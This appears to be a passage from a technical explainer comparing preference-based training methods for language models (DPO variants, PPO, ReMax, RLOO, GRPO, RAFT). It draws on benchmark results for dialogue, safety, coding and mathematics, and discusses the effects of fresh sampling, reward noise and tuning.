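The next table covers four datasets. HH-RLHF contains dialogues, and its column gives the average score from a reward model not used in training. SafeRLHF contains requests that could lead to harmful answers, and its two columns give the share of safe responses and a helpfulness score relative to Beaver, an earlier model. APPS and CodeContest contain programming problems. A model gets five attempts at each APPS problem. For each CodeContest problem, it writes 1,000 programs, runs them on the public tests and submits ten. The first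 three columns show results for Llama-2-7B, and the last two for CodeLlama-34B.

| Method | HH-RLHF score | SafeRLHF, safe | SafeRLHF, helpfulness | APPS, introductory | CodeContest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 0.532 | 52.1% | −2.12 | 38.6% | 15.2% |
| DPO | 0.611 | 95.8% | −2.86 | – | 0.0% |
| Iterative DPO | 0.678 | 99.9% | −2.96 | 34.2% | 3.2% |
| PPO | 0.718 | 99.5% | +1.69 | 44.4% | 22.4% |

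On dialogue, iterative DPO closes about 60% of the gap between DPO and PPO. When GPT-4 compared answers, PPO beat DPO in 42% of comparisons and lost 30%, with the rest tied. PPO beat iterative DPO in 36% and lost 28%. Fresh samples labeled by a reward model therefore account for only part of PPO's advantage.

The helpfulness figures make ordinary DPO look weaker than it is. Xu and colleagues labelled each SafeRLHF pair by helpfulness if both responses were safe and by safety otherwise. They then filtered the data in stages to make DPO safer. After they removed pairs of two unsafe responses, DPO gave safe answers 80.8% of the time and scored 2.46 for helpfulness, higher than PPO's 1.69. They then removed pairs of two safe responses, the only pairs labelled by helpfulness, which raised safety to 95.8% but lowered helpfulness to −2.86. The comparison with PPO uses this last version of DPO.

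PPO could still combine safety and helpfulness better than any of these DPO runs. With further supervised training on safe responses, it reached 99.6% safety and a helpfulness score of 4.47. Iterative DPO also scored high on safety, and with the older Llama 1 model it reached 100%, compared with 98.6% for PPO. But its helpfulness score stayed close to −3 through all four rounds.

The differences were largest in programming. On APPS, PPO received a reward of 10 for a program that passed every test and 0 for any other. For iterative DPO, Xu and colleagues sampled five programs per problem from the starting model and used the same tests to label them correct or incorrect. When all five failed, they used a solution from the dataset as the chosen response. Both methods therefore had almost error-free feedback, yet iterative DPO scored below the supervised model at all three model sizes.

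The borrowed solutions may have contributed to this failure. On hard problems, a person wrote the chosen program and the model wrote the rejected one, so DPO could tell them apart by coding style without learning what made one correct. PPO never trained on the human solutions.

On CodeContest, ordinary DPO trained the model on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset. After one pass over the data, the model wrote many meaningless fragments and solved no problems. Likelihood displacement is a plausible cause, since two programs for the same problem can share much of their text.

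PPO's success depended heavily on tuning. The ablation on APPS started from an untuned version with 64 responses per batch and added three changes one after another.

| Version of PPO | APPS, introductory | APPS, competition |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 18.0% | 1.1% |
| With normalised advantages | 38.1% | 4.6% |
| And larger batches | 42.3% | 7.5% |
| And a slowly updated reference policy | 44.4% | 9.1% |

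Normalising the advantages puts them on a common scale, and larger batches average out more sampling noise. The reference policy is slowly updated to follow the policy in training, so the KL penalty restrains the trained policy less. Without these changes, PPO solved far fewer introductory problems than iterative DPO, which solved 34.2%. Differences in tuning could also explain why PPO beat DPO on dialogue here but lost to it by a wide margin in *Back to Basics*. Model size matters too, since at 7 billion parameters tuned PPO did no better on APPS than the supervised model (29.4% against 30.0%).

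### Fresh samples or the size of the reward?

DPO and ReMax differ both in where their responses come from and in how they use scores. These two choices can vary independently.

| | Training uses only which response is better | Training uses the size of the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Stored responses | DPO | InfoNCA, regression on reward gaps |
| Fresh responses | Online DPO | ReMax, RLOO, GRPO |

ReMax differs from ordinary DPO both in using fresh samples and in using the size of the scores, so comparing the two methods can't separate these effects. The labels also usually come from a reward model instead of annotators. The previous section compared methods in the top row. Isolating the effect of fresh samples requires comparing methods down the left-hand column, with the same scorer throughout. Isolating the effect of score size requires comparing methods within the bottom row.

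Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, made both comparisons with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. During DPO training, a separate copy of the policy generated the responses. The researchers updated this copy after every training step in online DPO, every 5, 10 or 100 steps in semi-online DPO, and never in offline DPO, so all the offline responses came from the starting model.

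For chat, the reward model Athene-RM-8B scored several responses to each real user's prompt. DPO trained on the highest-scoring response against the lowest, while GRPO used all the scores. For mathematics, a checker compared each answer with the known solution. DPO trained on a random correct answer against a random incorrect one, skipping prompts where the answers were all correct or all wrong, from which GRPO also learns nothing.

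The GRPO formula in this experiment leaves out the division by the standard deviation, so its advantages differ from RLOO's only in scale. Every update also used fresh samples, so the comparison is close to a test of online DPO against RLOO.

The mathematics columns in the table give the percentage of correct answers. The AlpacaEval column gives the length-controlled win rate with GPT-4 as the judge, and the last two columns give Arena-Hard scores, each with a different judge.

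| Training method | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard, GPT-4 | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| DPO, new samples every 100 steps | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – | – |
| DPO, every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| DPO, every 5 steps | – | – | 78.7 | 58.5 | 49.8 |
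| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Fresh samples made a large difference. Online DPO beat offline DPO by 5 points on Math500 and by 30 on AlpacaEval, with the same loss and scorer. On mathematics, updating the copy of the model that generates samples only every 100 steps worked as well as updating it every step. This makes training easier to organise, because developers can generate many responses in parallel instead of waiting for each update.

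GRPO had no consistent advantage over online DPO, even though it could use the sizes of the score gaps and DPO could not. They were practically equal on mathematics, as one might expect when a checker gives only two possible scores. On chat, where the scores vary continuously, online DPO won clearly on AlpacaEval, but the result on Arena-Hard depended on the judge. Online DPO led by 3.7 points with GPT-4 as the judge, and GRPO led by 3.9 with GPT-4o. The 95% confidence intervals did not overlap in either case.

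Differences in the reference policy may have made the effect of fresh samples look larger than it was. Lanchantin and colleagues kept the reference fixed in some DPO configurations and updated it together with the copy of the model that generates samples in others. Updating the reference can let the policy move much further from the starting model, as in REBEL. An offline run with a smaller β could move a similar distance, so comparing the runs at equal KL divergence would better isolate the effect of sampling.

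Every version of DPO in the experiment, even offline DPO, used a reward model or a checker to label its pairs. The results therefore suggest that the size of the scores matters little when responses are sampled during training, but that something still has to judge each new response. A trained reward model makes this practical for chat, where annotators would otherwise have to label new pairs throughout training.

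### What changes when the pairs are fresh

In the running example, all six pairs of different responses are equally likely under the reference policy, so A and B are paired 17% of the time. At the optimum for α = 1, A–B pairs rise to 59% and C–D pairs fall from 17% to 1%. Fresh sampling therefore shifts labels to the comparison that matters most for the policy's current behaviour.

Stored pairs also have less effect as training continues, because DPO gives little weight to pairs whose responses the policy already separates by a wide margin. Once the policy has learned to avoid D, training on more pairs in which D is rejected changes it little.

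In this small example, a large stored dataset would contain every pair, so fresh samples would only speed up learning. With real text, fresh samples also include responses that are missing from the stored pairs. If the policy starts to favour a bad response outside its data, online DPO can correct the error as ReMax does, provided the scorer gives that response a low score.

Fresh samples helped little or not at all on tasks that Swamy and colleagues designed so that checking a response would be as hard as writing one. The benefit therefore depends on the task, how accurately the scorer rates new responses, and where the responses come from.

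### When the scores are noisy

*Back to Basics* provides another comparison within the bottom row of the grid, between RAFT and RLOO. Both use fresh samples and the same reward model, but RAFT uses the scores only to select the best response. With two samples per prompt, RLOO beat RAFT by 2.1 points on summaries, 9.9 on dialogue with Pythia and 3.8 on dialogue with Llama. RLOO also learns from the worse response, which RAFT discards, so its gains may not come from using the size of the scores.

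The researchers then added random noise to the rewards. Noise with a standard deviation of 3 or 5 reduced the reward RAFT reached far more than the reward RLOO reached. In the running example, A scores one point higher than B, but if each score has independent noise with a standard deviation of 3, B comes out ahead 41% of the time, and RAFT then trains on B. In RLOO, positive and negative errors cancel on average, so the noise makes individual updates less precise but leaves their average direction unchanged.

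Online DPO also relies on the ranking, so this kind of noise should weaken its signal too. Pairing the best of several responses with the worst makes online DPO more robust to the noise, because their true scores usually differ more. With the same noise, D outranks A only 24% of the time. Lanchantin and colleagues formed their chat pairs this way, which may help explain why online DPO performed about as well as GRPO.

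The errors of actual reward models are different. A typical reward model gives the same response the same score each time, so if it overrates a response, repeated sampling does not cancel the error. Using the size of the score can make the error more harmful. If an exploit scores 5 and the other responses score between −1 and 2, RLOO gives the exploit a very large advantage, while online DPO treats it like any other chosen response.

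### How ReMax compares with online DPO

Li and colleagues' original experiment compares ReMax only with offline DPO. The newer ReMax experiments described earlier mostly compare it with other policy gradient methods. In Wang and colleagues' study of long mathematical reasoning, for example, ReMax nearly matched GRPO.

Lanchantin and colleagues found that GRPO and online DPO perform about equally well on mathematics. Combined with the previous result, this suggests that ReMax and online DPO would also be close. The inference is indirect because the studies used different models and response lengths. A direct test could give both methods the same prompts, checker and number of generated responses.

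ReMax trains on only one of the two responses it generates. Online DPO can sample two responses and train on both, but with a checker it learns only when one is correct and the other is wrong. For two independent samples, this happens half the time at a success rate of 50%, but only 18% of the time at a success rate of 90%.

ReMax also wastes many samples on easy problems. If the greedy answer is correct on a problem with a 90% success rate, only about 10% of sampled responses give a nonzero advantage. For both methods, generating more responses per prompt raises the chance of getting responses with different rewards.

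### What developers use

The first widely used chat models were trained with PPO. Li and colleagues list GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-2-Chat, and Xu and colleagues add Claude. DPO was more common among the open models that led academic benchmarks at the time. Xu and colleagues tried to explain this contrast, and their ablations suggest that poor tuning was one reason for PPO's weak benchmark results.

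By 2025, GRPO had taken over much of PPO's role. Lanchantin and colleagues describe DPO and GRPO as the standard methods for aligning language models, and attribute GRPO's spread to its success in training reasoning models. The survey *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) emphasizes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a checker supplies the score. This lets developers keep an explicit reward without training a reward model.

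A model for general use needs training on both kinds of task. Lanchantin and colleagues took a model trained on chat with online DPO and continued training it on mathematics, and also tried the reverse order. In a third run, they mixed the two in every batch, using the checker for mathematics and the reward model for chat. Combining both kinds of reward gave better average results across all tasks than training on only one kind, and better chat results than training on chat alone.

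These combined runs do not fit the usual division between DPO and reinforcement learning. They used DPO's training loss, but the policy generated its own responses, and a reward model or a checker scored them. The size of each score was discarded only when the responses were formed into pairs.
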